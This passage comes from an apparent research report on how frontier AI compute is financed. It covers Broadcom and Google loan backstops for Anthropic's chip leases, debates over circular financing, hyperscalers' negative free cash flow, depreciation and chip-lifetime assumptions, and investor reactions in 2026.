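| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 | 1.300 | 7.7 |
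| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 | 3.250 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 | 5.700 | 13.3 |
| Total | | 1,428 | 15.183 | 10.6 |

River Bend and Meridian Arc have over 50% more debt per megawatt than the other three. These two may cost more to build, or their owners may be putting in less of their own money.

Lake Mariner shows how the parties divide the risk. TeraWulf has promised to fund completing the buildings. Fluidstack starts paying rent on each building when it is delivered, under a ten-year lease that it can extend twice, by five years each time. Google's backstop for each building takes effect only when that building's lease begins. In return for the backstop, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt.

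Lake Mariner's lenders charge 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 investors in the TPU deal, although a large technology company supports both loans. Epoch AI thinks the rate reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. At that rate, a year's delay across the whole site would cost $248 million in interest before any rent came in.

### The $63 billion deal

On 26 October 2026, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* set out a larger deal of the same type. A new special purpose vehicle will buy Broadcom's accelerators and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. The three banks are arranging the senior loans, which have the first claim on the equipment, and Broadcom supports an amount equal to those loans. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*,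 a Reuters report, put the senior loans at about $43.5 billion.

Broadcom's support covers 69% of the October debt, compared with 87% of the June debt. The part without a backstop rose from $4.5 billion to about $19.5 billion, which suggests that lenders had become more willing to rely on Anthropic and its chips alone. But Broadcom described Blackstone as the only provider of the "committed portion" of the junior debt. *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, 董's summary of reporting by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg, put Blackstone's share at $9 billion, about half of the junior debt. The rest apparently still needed buyers.

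Broadcom's possible payment follows a formula, according to 董:

Broadcom's payment = 72.5% of the lease payments still owed − sale value of the racks

Broadcom pays nothing if the result is negative. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion still to pay and the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. Lenders would recover $29 billion in total and lose the remaining $11 billion, with junior lenders bearing most of the loss. Broadcom considers such a payment unlikely.

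The deal almost failed because some of the banks considered leaving in the final weeks. Interest rates had risen, and the banks thought the pay was too low for the risk. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, spent the last weekend negotiating with them and kept them in by agreeing to higher rates and stronger protection against losses.

### Notes that stand in for rent

Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. The contract took effect on 31 March 2026 and allows up to $42 billion of notes, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). Anthropic can give Broadcom the notes only in place of quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes under an equipment lease, so it receives no cash.

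The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic doesn't pay the interest as it falls due. Each quarter's interest is added to the debt, and the next quarter's interest is charged on the larger sum:

debt after n quarters = amount drawn × (1 + yearly rate ÷ 4)ⁿ

After three years, $1 billion of rent paid this way becomes a debt of $1.31 billion at 9%, or $1.47 billion at 13%.

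The full $42 billion is about a third of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic expects to pay to lease Broadcom's chips. The notes let Anthropic run those chips for a time without using cash, which helps if its revenue is growing quickly. If revenue stalls, the debt keeps growing while Anthropic has less money to repay it. Dina (2026) reported in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic warned in its filing of potential conflicts of interest from the loan.

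### Suppliers as shareholders

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all invested in Anthropic, and all four earn money when it uses more compute. Their investments come from Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, and the minimum spending is from Anthropic's November filing:

| Supplier | Invested or promised, $ billion | Anthropic's minimum cloud spending, $ billion | Investment as a share of spending |
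|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33 (13 paid by June 2026, up to 20 more) | 110.0 | 30% |
| Google | 40 (10 at once, 30 on milestones; excludes earlier investments) | 121.3 | 33% |
| Microsoft | 5 | 44.9 | 11% |
| Nvidia | 10 | Sells mainly through cloud companies | – |

Google can make its $30 billion conditional on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, which Anthropic redacted in the published contract. Part of Amazon's funding is a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute, so Anthropic can draw on it as the bills arrive. Cape Fear Advisors found that the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, and that Amazon receives convertible notes or shares in return for what Anthropic draws.

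The suppliers have limited formal power as shareholders, and their influence comes more from the chips and credit they provide. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". The contracts also cap Google's stake at 15% and Amazon's at 12%.

Some investors in AI developers have already made large gains on paper. By the end of March 2026, Amazon valued the $8 billion it had invested in Anthropic since 2023 at about $74 billion. It reported $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains in that quarter alone, without selling its stake.

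### The dispute over circular financing

Critics call these arrangements circular financing. Suppose a chip company invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chip company's products. The seller reports $10 billion of sales, all paid for with money it supplied. At a 75% gross margin like Nvidia's, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, so the seller has in effect swapped them for shares priced at $10 billion. The developer can still train models on the chips, but the sale is poor evidence of demand because it might not have happened without the investment.

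Broadcom, the clearest example in this group, sells chips for Anthropic's use, guarantees loans that pay for them and has agreed to accept notes in place of rent. In *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, Campbell and Pau described the June backstop as a risky way for Broadcom to increase its own sales.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts also support the critics. About 81% of its cost of revenue went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. Microsoft and SoftBank, another investor, were also customers and provided about 9% of its revenue, or $1.17 billion. OpenAI depended on investors to cover most of its spending.

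Anthropic's 2026 accounts are the best evidence that suppliers' investments can't have paid for most of its compute. In the first nine months of the year, its operations brought in more cash than they used. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so over its whole history it had spent only about $10 billion more than its operations brought in.

This evidence has two gaps. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, and most of the revenue Anthropic receives through them probably comes from their customers. But the published figures don't show how much the three companies spend on Claude for their own use. The accounts also cover only past bills. Anthropic's committed payments will rise well above its current revenue, and suppliers have promised far more money for the coming years than they have paid so far.

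The critics are therefore mostly right about OpenAI in 2025 and mostly wrong about Anthropic up to September 2026. For later years, the most useful figure would be the share of Anthropic's compute bill that suppliers fund:

supplier-funded share = (rent paid with notes + supplier investment spent on compute) ÷ total compute bill

If Anthropic leaves most of the $42 billion unused and keeps paying its rent from sales, its customers' spending is funding the chip orders. If it draws heavily on the notes while its revenue growth slows, Broadcom's own credit is funding part of the demand for Broadcom's chips. Revenue from suppliers' internal use of Claude would need a similar check.

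The suppliers' risks are linked, even if customers pay for everything today. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a large customer, owe money on its guarantees and hold notes that Anthropic might never repay.

### Who can borrow on these terms

Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Its main evidence was nearly $50 billion of debt for a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. But a TPU deal accounts for 69% of that debt, and it became public in June 2026, after annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. Although the lenders may have agreed to some of the terms earlier, the deal is weaker evidence that investors will lend to a developer before its sales grow rapidly.

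The October deal partly supports Epoch AI's conclusion, since Anthropic's partners arranged almost twice as much financing as in June. It also shows that the terms depend on Broadcom, which had to improve them to stop banks from leaving.

A developer that wants similar financing needs enough revenue to make a five-year lease credible and, for most of the debt, a financially strong supplier that wants the sale. OpenAI has both, and Broadcom's platform with Apollo and Blackstone is meant to serve both OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Nvidia and six financial firms, including Blackstone, agreed to raise more than $500 billion for AI and help customers finance Nvidia's chips, according to 杨 in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*. The same outlet reported in October that Broadcom planned to raise $30 billion in debt for OpenAI.

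Small developers would gain little from a similar lease. Lease payments of $8.2 billion a year were about 17% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May. MiniMax's revenue in 2025 was running at about $71 million a year. Spending 17% of that on a lease would pay for roughly $50 million of hardware, enough for about 1.5 megawatts.

### What could close the market

One limit on this financing is how many more loans Broadcom can guarantee. Its platform aims to finance more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At the June price of about $34.5 billion per gigawatt, that would cost about $690 billion, close to the $700 billion estimate relayed by Newsquawk. The average over two and a half years would be $276 billion a year, about 60% of the more than $455 billion in AI-related financing worldwide from January to late October 2026.

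S&P called Broadcom's June backstop a "debt-like obligation" with a "modestly negative impact" on its credit. Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short period would increase the risk. Broadcom's two guarantees for Anthropic already add up to about $72.5 billion, on top of the promised notes. A downgrade would make its backstop less valuable to lenders just as developers needed more of it.

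Lenders can also take on only so much AI debt. 董 reported that some banks had sold AI loans at a discount to make room for new ones, while others were holding loans they couldn't sell at a good price. Morgan Stanley had roughly doubled the yield on about $300 million of bonds for a Kansas City data centre run by the cloud company Lambda, and still found few buyers. The Wall Street Journal reported that Apollo had not finished selling the debt from the June deal to other investors, but Apollo said it had.

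The next large test will be the banks' sale of about $21 billion of bonds backed by the October loans, which they hope to begin in the first quarter of 2027. The banks have promised to cap the interest rate on the loans, so if market rates rise above that cap, they will have to sell at a loss or keep the debt, which would leave them less room for the next deal.

Higher interest rates alone would probably not stop Anthropic. Raising the rate on $63 billion from 7% to 9% would increase five equal yearly payments from $15.4 billion to $16.2 billion, or about 5%. A developer whose revenue is growing quickly can absorb that. A refusal to lend would do much more damage. Lenders might refuse after a missed payment, a collapse in the resale value of used chips or a sharp fall in Anthropic's revenue. Broadcom might also limit supply. According to Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Anthropic's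 expansion to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity depends on Anthropic's commercial success.

Lenders have already committed most of the money for the systems that Anthropic will start receiving in 2027. If the bond sale failed, those deliveries could still go ahead, and the shortage would first affect orders for 2028 and later. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore reasonable for Anthropic through 2027. After 2027, it depends on whether investors buy much more of this debt than they have so far.

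## How capital spending reduces free cash flow

The hyperscalers that rent capacity to Anthropic and OpenAI used to pay for new data centres mainly with cash from their existing businesses. In the latest quarter, four of the five largest spenders paid more for property and equipment than their operations brought in.

| $ billion | Capital spending, 2025 | Plan for 2026 | Operating cash flow, latest quarter | Free cash flow, latest quarter |
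|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 91 | 195–205 | 42.3 | −9.1 |
| Amazon | 128 | 220 | about 42 | about −34 |
| Meta | 72 | 135–145 | 32.8 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 118 | about 170 | 58.0 | 18.6 |
| Oracle | 56 (year to May 2026) | 90–95 (year to May 2027) | 23.1 | −5.4 |

The first four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025 and plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, about 80% more. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI. Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

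Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. Operating cash flow therefore averaged about $42 billion a quarter, while capital spending in the third quarter was $75.9 billion. These quarterly figures are estimates.

The companies also define capital spending differently. Microsoft's yearly figures include finance leases, which work much like purchases with borrowed money, but its free cash flow subtracts only cash payments for property and equipment. Meta's capital spending figures include repayments on its finance leases, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

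### Epoch AI's forecast and the results

In June 2026, Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the five companies' accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year and cash capital spending about 70%. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The ratio of spending to cash flow would grow about 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.38), so a group that spends 85% of its operating cash flow would reach 100% in about six months.

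The results match the combined forecast. The third-quarter figures in the table add up to about $230 billion of capital spending and about $198 billion of operating cash flow, a shortfall of $32 billion. For the first nine months of 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports $556.9 billion of spending and $542.9 billion of cash flow. The five companies therefore had a surplus of roughly $18 billion in the first half and lost all of it in the third quarter. Spending had not previously exceeded cash flow over a comparable period in data going back to 2011.

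Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. Its trends implied that free cash flow would turn negative around the first quarter of 2027 at Alphabet and around the third at Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, at minus $5.9 billion. Meta (2026) reported free cash flow of $784 million for that quarter, but it turned negative in the next. Microsoft, which the trends put last, in 2028, still has a comfortable surplus.

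Professional forecasters were also too optimistic. The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reported in July that Bank of America expected Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, but not Alphabet, to run out of free cash flow by the end of the year. Alphabet's results contradicted the forecast for Alphabet within days. Analysts expected the four companies to have combined free cash flow of about $4 billion in the third quarter, but the figures in the table add up to about minus $26 billion.

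Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative early partly because its capital spending more than doubled in a year, to $51.4 billion in the third quarter. Its operating cash flow also fell by 13% (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Taxes, inventory, unpaid customer bills and similar items used $17.4 billion of cash, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. If they had again added $3.8 billion, free cash flow would have been about $12 billion.

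Some of the cash went into inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September. Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but it had begun selling complete TPU systems to other companies. Hardware that Google makes to sell counts as inventory, so paying for it reduces operating cash flow and doesn't appear in capital spending.

The shortfall will probably grow. Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its 2026 plan. If operating cash flow stays at this year's average of $42 billion a quarter, free cash flow will be between minus $21 billion and minus $31 billion.

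The companies have covered the gap by borrowing, selling shares and paying less to shareholders. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares in the third quarter. The five companies together spent $13.6 billion on share buybacks in nine months, down from $81.8 billion a year earlier. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) puts Meta's cash and securities at more than $82 billion, so a deficit of $2 billion a quarter is no immediate threat.

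### Why profit stays high while cash runs out

Alphabet's operating profit rose by 30% in the same quarter that its free cash flow fell to minus $9.1 billion. Capital spending reduces profit only through depreciation, and when spending grows quickly, most of that depreciation is on assets bought in earlier years, when the company spent much less.

Suppose spending grows at a rate g each year and every asset lasts L years. If the company charges a full year of depreciation in the year of purchase,

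depreciation ÷ this year's spending = (1 ÷ L) × [1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)² + … + 1/(1 + g)ᴸ⁻¹]

With 80% growth and a five-year life, this is

0.2 × (1 + 0.556 + 0.309 + 0.171 + 0.095) = 0.43

A company that spends $100 billion in a year charges only $43 billion against that year's profit. The charge falls to about $33 billion if the company buys its equipment evenly through the year and starts depreciating each purchase when it arrives.

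Alphabet's ratio was even lower, with third-quarter depreciation of $8.4 billion, or 16% of its capital spending. Spending has grown faster than in the example, and buildings last much longer than five years. Depreciation also doesn't start until an asset is ready for use, so a half-built data centre uses a lot of cash without reducing profit.

Gains on investments can further widen the gap between net income and free cash flow. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion, which included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, mainly on its stake in Anthropic. Amazon can't spend those gains on data centres unless it sells some of its holdings.

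### What happens when spending stops growing

Depreciation keeps rising for years after spending levels off, because large recent purchases replace smaller old ones. In the following example, operations bring in a constant $90 billion a year, and spending stays at $100 billion a year after several years of 80% growth. The example excludes tax and interest.

| $ billion | Capital spending | Depreciation | Profit | Free cash flow |
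|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of growth | 100 | 43 | 47 | −10 |
| One year later | 100 | 61 | 29 | −10 |
| Two years later | 100 | 77 | 13 | −10 |
| Three years later | 100 | 91 | −1 | −10 |
| Four years later | 100 | 100 | −10 | −10 |

Profit falls by $57 billion even though sales and capital spending haven't changed. Cutting capital spending raises free cash flow much sooner than it raises profit. If the company halved its capital spending in the first year after growth stopped, free cash flow would rise from minus $10 billion to $40 billion, but depreciation would still rise, to $51 billion.

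The example leaves out the extra cash that the new equipment should bring in. The company's operating cash flow would need to grow by about 13% a year to keep profit at $47 billion. The five companies' cash flow has recently grown at nearly twice that rate, so a pause in spending growth would reduce their profits only if sales growth also slowed sharply.

Forecasts already show hyperscalers' capital spending levelling off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. If every asset lasted five years, yearly depreciation would roughly triple, from about $350 billion in 2026 to $1.08 trillion in 2030. Buildings last longer, so the actual increase would be smaller, but most of it would still come after spending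 had levelled off.

### How long accelerators last

Companies choose how many years to spread the cost of their servers over. In 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle used periods of up to six years. That January, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half years.

The best-known critic is Michael Burry, an investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2025, he argued that Nvidia's chips have a useful life of only two to three years, and estimated that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Dubach argues in *AI Capex Arms Race* that if the cost of inference falls 50- to 200-fold a year, existing GPUs could become uneconomic sooner than companies assume in their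 accounts. But part of that fall comes from better software and smaller models, which also make old chips more productive.

The evidence from older chips mostly favours the companies. On Oracle's September earnings call, Clay Magouyrk, one of its chief executives, said that Oracle had renewed the contract or found a new customer for every GPU whose contract ended in the June–August quarter, at a price 20% above the original. Most of those GPUs had been in use for at least four years. Customers were using 97.9% of Oracle's GPU capacity.

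This is strong evidence that three years was too short for chips bought around 2022, but it is weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026. Oracle renewed its contracts during a shortage, and the industry's stock of four-year-old chips is small. Hyperscalers spent $159 billion in 2022, about a fifth of their 2026 total. In 2030, far more old chips will compete for customers, alongside newer chips that do more work with the same electricity.

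A chip can also remain in use after it no longer earns enough to justify its book value. In the earlier cost comparison, electricity, operations and the building came to about 41 cents an hour for a GB200. An owner who could rent it out for only 60 cents an hour would still do better than by switching it off, but would recover very little of the purchase price.

Resale values are another way to check the useful life assumed in a company's accounts. If hardware keeps 72% of its value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, it is worth 37% of its purchase price after three years. The accounts would then value it at 50% of that price with a six-year life, 40% with a five-year life and nothing with a three-year life. Under the 72% assumption, a five-year life is about right and a six-year life is somewhat optimistic.

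### What a shorter life would do to profit

A $60 billion purchase adds $10 billion a year in depreciation if spread over six years, or $20 billion a year if spread over three. Compared with the six-year schedule, the three-year schedule lowers profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years and raises it by the same amount in each of the next three. Total depreciation is the same under both schedules, and the choice affects cash flow only through taxes.

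Microsoft's capital spending in its latest quarter, including finance leases, was $45.2 billion. Amy Hood, its finance chief, said that about three-quarters went on short-lived assets, mainly processors and GPUs. Depreciation on that equipment, worth about $34 billion, would be $5.7 billion a year over six years or $11.3 billion a year over three. For four such quarters of purchases, using three years instead of six would reduce yearly profit by about $23 billion before tax. Microsoft's net profit is about $147 billion a year at the current rate.

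A year earlier, short-lived assets made up only half of Microsoft's capital spending, the Chinese news service Cailian Press reported, so the assumption about chip life now affects more of that spending. The assumption also matters more when spending is growing. If a company spends $100 billion on chips this year after increasing its spending by 80% a year, this year's depreciation is about $36 billion with a six-year chip life and $62 billion with a three-year life.

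If spending instead stayed at $100 billion a year for six years, annual depreciation would end up at $100 billion whether chips lasted three years or six. But with three-year chips, the same budget would maintain only half as many.

### Capacity for customers and for a company's own models

None of the five companies publishes how much of its capital spending supports its own frontier models. Their contracts with customers give a rough idea of how much of the new capacity is for other people:

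| Company | Main purpose of new capacity | Contracted revenue still to come, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Cloud customers and its own software | 677 |
| Oracle | Cloud customers | 664 |
| Amazon | Mostly cloud customers | 578 |
| Alphabet | Cloud customers, search, advertising and Gemini | 568 |
| Meta | Its own apps and models | – |

These totals include ordinary cloud and software contracts as well as AI. Oracle doesn't train frontier models, so its spending mainly helps other developers train theirs. Magouyrk said OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas. Buying the hardware reduced Oracle's free cash flow, while OpenAI got the better model. Most of Amazon's $220 billion is also for its cloud business, whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

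Alphabet's spending is harder to divide. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind was using just under a third of Google's compute at the end of 2025. If capital spending followed the same proportions, about $63 billion of a $200 billion plan would support DeepMind, including the cost of serving its models. This figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because Google also rents hardware and spends on buildings, ordinary servers and capacity that will open in later years.

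Meta uses most of its computing capacity itself. It can shift chips from advertising to its frontier lab without breaking a cloud contract, but it has no comparable backlog of cloud orders to help pay for new chips, so it has to recover their cost through its own products.

Cloud contracts make a hyperscaler's spending less speculative only if the customers can pay. Anthropic's minimum commitments equal about 21% of Alphabet's contracted revenue and 19% of Amazon's, while OpenAI's $300 billion data-centre contract with Oracle equals 45% of Oracle's. These percentages may be slightly off because the companies don't say exactly how much of each contract their totals include. Anthropic had positive free cash flow in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI made a large loss in 2025. Oracle is therefore taking more risk on OpenAI, its largest customer, than Alphabet or Amazon is on Anthropic.

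Some customers now share the upfront cost. Oracle said its new AI contracts in the June–August quarter, worth more than $30 billion, needed no extra capital from Oracle because customers would pay in advance, supply their own hardware or use similar arrangements. It expects capital spending of $90–95 billion this fiscal year, but a net cash cost of no more than $70 billion. Advance payments may also partly explain why its operating cash flow in the latest quarter was more than two-thirds of the total for the whole previous year.

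### Leases and future commitments

A company can add capacity without reporting any capital spending at first:

| How the company gets the capacity | Cash capital spending at the start | Where the later payments appear |
|---|---|---|
| Buys and pays on delivery | Full price | No later payments |
| Signs a finance lease | Little or none | Repayments under financing, interest usually under operations |
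| Rents cloud capacity or signs an ordinary lease | None | Operating cash flow |
| Orders chips for a later year | None, apart from any deposit | Capital spending, mostly on delivery |

The usual definition of free cash flow leaves out repayments on finance leases. The choice of measure can make a large difference. Microsoft's cash capital spending more than doubled in a year, but its capital spending including finance leases rose by only 30%. Microsoft attributed the difference to the timing of payments and to leases making up a smaller share of spending.

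In July, Alphabet said it would rent more computing capacity from other companies until its own sites were ready. This rent adds to its operating costs instead of its capital spending. Meta (2026) listed cloud rental among the infrastructure costs that would account for most of its expense growth this year.

Alphabet's quarterly filing shows that a company can have large commitments outside its capital spending. In *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Rijo (2026) found $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for items including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Alphabet had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started. Together, these are more than five times its planned capital spending for 2026. Alphabet also has $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees, such as those for Fluidstack's sites.

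Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion of future spending commitments across all five companies by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count covers data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items. In June, *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (South, 2026) put hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet obligations at nearly $1 trillion. The two counts probably cover different things, so they don't show that commitments tripled in four months.

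The $3 trillion equals about three and a half years of the five companies' combined planned capital spending, but Vanguard's forecasts already include part of it. An order for chips becomes capital spending when the company pays for the chips, so adding the full $3 trillion to the forecasts would count many chips twice. The forecasts are less likely to include the long leases and energy contracts.

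The commitments also make it harder to restore free cash flow by cutting spending. If demand weakened, a hyperscaler could stop placing new orders, but it would still have to pay for chip orders it couldn't cancel and buildings it had already leased.

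## How investors react and whether that limits spending

The largest hyperscalers now spend more than their operations bring in, so they need continued funding from lenders and shareholders. Several times in 2026, investors sold shares in response to these companies' results. A lower share price makes training more expensive to fund, but the extra cost is small for a very large company. By early December, neither Alphabet nor Meta had cut its spending plan in response to a fall in its share price.

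### The main falls of 2026

| Date | What fell | Spending news | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Alphabet, more than 7% | 2026 plan raised by $15 billion; negative free cash flow | Tesla fell 14.5% |
| 22 October | Meta, 7% | Low end of 2026 plan raised by $5 billion; no figure for 2027 | New non-voting shares |
| 29 October | Alphabet, 12.6% | 2026 plan unchanged; large increase expected in 2027 | Profit below forecasts; slower growth in search |
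| 5 November | Nasdaq Composite, 5.5% | General worry about AI spending | US midterm elections |
| 4 December | Nasdaq Composite, to 24,187 | Wider AI sell-off | Expected rise in interest rates |

Alphabet's shares fell in July although its cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year. *Alphabet and Tesla AI spending worries shake tech stocks* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that investors objected to the company's higher spending plan and its first negative free cash flow since going public. Tesla's results also hurt technology shares that day, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 2.2%. Jason Lemire, an investment manager, told Bloomberg that investors used to welcome higher capital spending but "now it is the less the better" (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry*, 2026).

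Meta beat forecasts for revenue and adjusted earnings in October, but it wouldn't say how much it planned to spend in 2027, only that it expected "to continue investing aggressively". Phillips read the drop in Meta's share price as a sign that investors were growing wary of data-centre spending. A new share class gave them another reason to sell, because it suggested that Meta would issue more shares.

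Alphabet's second fall was larger than its first, even though it had not changed its 2026 plan. The company earned $2.12 a share, but analysts had expected about $3.01. Losses on investments explain 55 cents of the 89-cent gap, according to *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026). Revenue from search and related advertising grew 12%, down from 17% the quarter before, and some investors feared that AI answers were replacing ordinary searches. Cloud revenue more than doubled. *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026) nevertheless linked the fall to AI spending. The profit miss and the slowdown in search probably mattered at least as much, because they were newer information.

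The November sell-off had broader causes. The Nasdaq fell to 24,315 on 5 November, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors worried about financing, returns and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterms would slow data-centre construction. The next week, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left abruptly, although the company soon brought him back. Investors also worried about interest rates. By 24 November, the S&P 500 and the Dow Jones had each fallen at least 10% from their peaks.

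Shares recovered strongly in the last week of November and then fell again. The Nasdaq's 4 December close, reported in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026), was within 1% of its 5 November level. Most investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates by a quarter point at its meeting the following week, according to 中财网's *Anthropic股价强势反弹 重回IPO后高点* (2026). Higher rates lower the present value of profits expected far in the future, so they can bring down AI shares even if no company changes its plans.

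### What one day's fall can show

Economists use event studies to separate the effect of an announcement from the movement of the whole market. In the simplest version,

abnormal return = the share's return − the market's return

Alphabet fell about 7% on 23 July while the Nasdaq fell 2.2%, so its abnormal return was roughly −5%. This slightly understates the fall specific to Alphabet, because Alphabet is part of the Nasdaq. More importantly, an abnormal return measures the reaction to everything a company announced, so it can't show how much of Alphabet's fall came from the spending plan and how much from the rest of its results.

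To separate those effects, a researcher would need many announcements and a measure of how far each item differed from forecasts:

abnormal return = a + b × spending surprise + c × profit surprise + d × cloud surprise + error

If b is negative, investors dislike unexpected spending even when profit and cloud growth are as forecast. The five largest spenders together publish only 20 quarterly reports a year, often within days of one another. The estimate of b would therefore be rough and could change from year to year.

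Alphabet and Meta both raised their spending plans on the evening of 29 October 2025, which gives something close to a controlled comparison of investor reactions. The next day, Alphabet's shares rose about 2.5% and Meta's fell about 11%. Alphabet had cloud customers to pay for the new capacity and Meta did not, but Meta also reported a one-off tax charge of nearly $16 billion, which may explain part of the difference.

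Alphabet's cloud business grew much faster in 2026 than in 2025, but neither that growth nor $568 billion of contracted revenue protected its shares. One difference is that Alphabet could still pay for its own expansion in 2025, when its third-quarter free cash flow was $24.5 billion. A year later it was minus $9.1 billion. Microsoft, the only one of the four largest spenders with positive free cash flow in the latest quarter, was not among the stocks that fell most in late October, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Amazon's shares fell 7%, although its cloud sales had grown 39%.

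These cases suggest that investors reward higher spending when a company has paying customers for the capacity and can fund the spending from its own cash, though there are too few cases to establish a rule. Anthropic's shares rose after it disclosed about $900 billion of commitments, which suggests that very fast revenue growth can outweigh concerns about customers and cash.

### From share price to training budget

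A falling share price affects a company's budget when the company next needs something from investors or employees, but it doesn't reduce the cash the company already has.

If a company sells new shares, a lower price means that existing shareholders give up a larger part of the business for the same money:

part of the company sold = money raised ÷ (market value before the sale + money raised)

Business Standard reported that Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling new shares. The company was worth roughly $4 trillion before its October fall, so the sale would have given new investors 2.1% of the company. After the fall, the same sale would give them 2.4%. A one-day loss of about $500 billion therefore makes a very large share sale only slightly more expensive.

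Lenders also watch the share price, because a company with valuable shares can sell some to repay its debts. They may charge more interest after the price falls, but this matters less to Alphabet than to a small cloud company that borrows most of what it spends. *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%* (Wheatley, 2026) reported concern that rising interest rates could make borrowing unaffordable for many smaller AI infrastructure companies. Frontier developers rent chips from some of these companies, so even a developer with plenty of cash could get its chips late if its supplier can't borrow.

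A fall in the share price affects a company more directly through share-based pay. Meta's share-based pay came to $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $28 billion a year. After a 7% fall, the company has to grant 7.5% more shares to provide the same pay, and shares it has already promised to employees lose value. Making up the difference in cash would cost Meta about $2 billion a year, compared with planned capital spending of at least $135 billion in 2026. The larger risk is that researchers leave for a company whose shares are rising.

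Companies can also free up money by ending share buybacks. Meta bought back $26.3 billion of shares in 2025, but by October 2026 it had bought none for four quarters, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026). The 2025 sum equals almost a fifth of Meta's spending plan for 2026. Shareholders in effect paid for part of the expansion by giving up buybacks, and Meta can't make that saving again.

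At most companies, shareholders who dislike the spending can also vote against the directors. That threat is weak at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds 60.6% of the votes and can elect the whole board himself. Meta's large cash reserves also protect it because it can wait for a better price before selling shares.

### Meta's non-voting shares

Zuckerberg owns only 13.4% of Meta's shares but controls the company because most of his shares carry ten votes each. When Meta issues ordinary shares, which carry one vote, his portion of the votes falls. The company used to offset this with buybacks, but by late 2025 it had decided it needed outside capital for AI.

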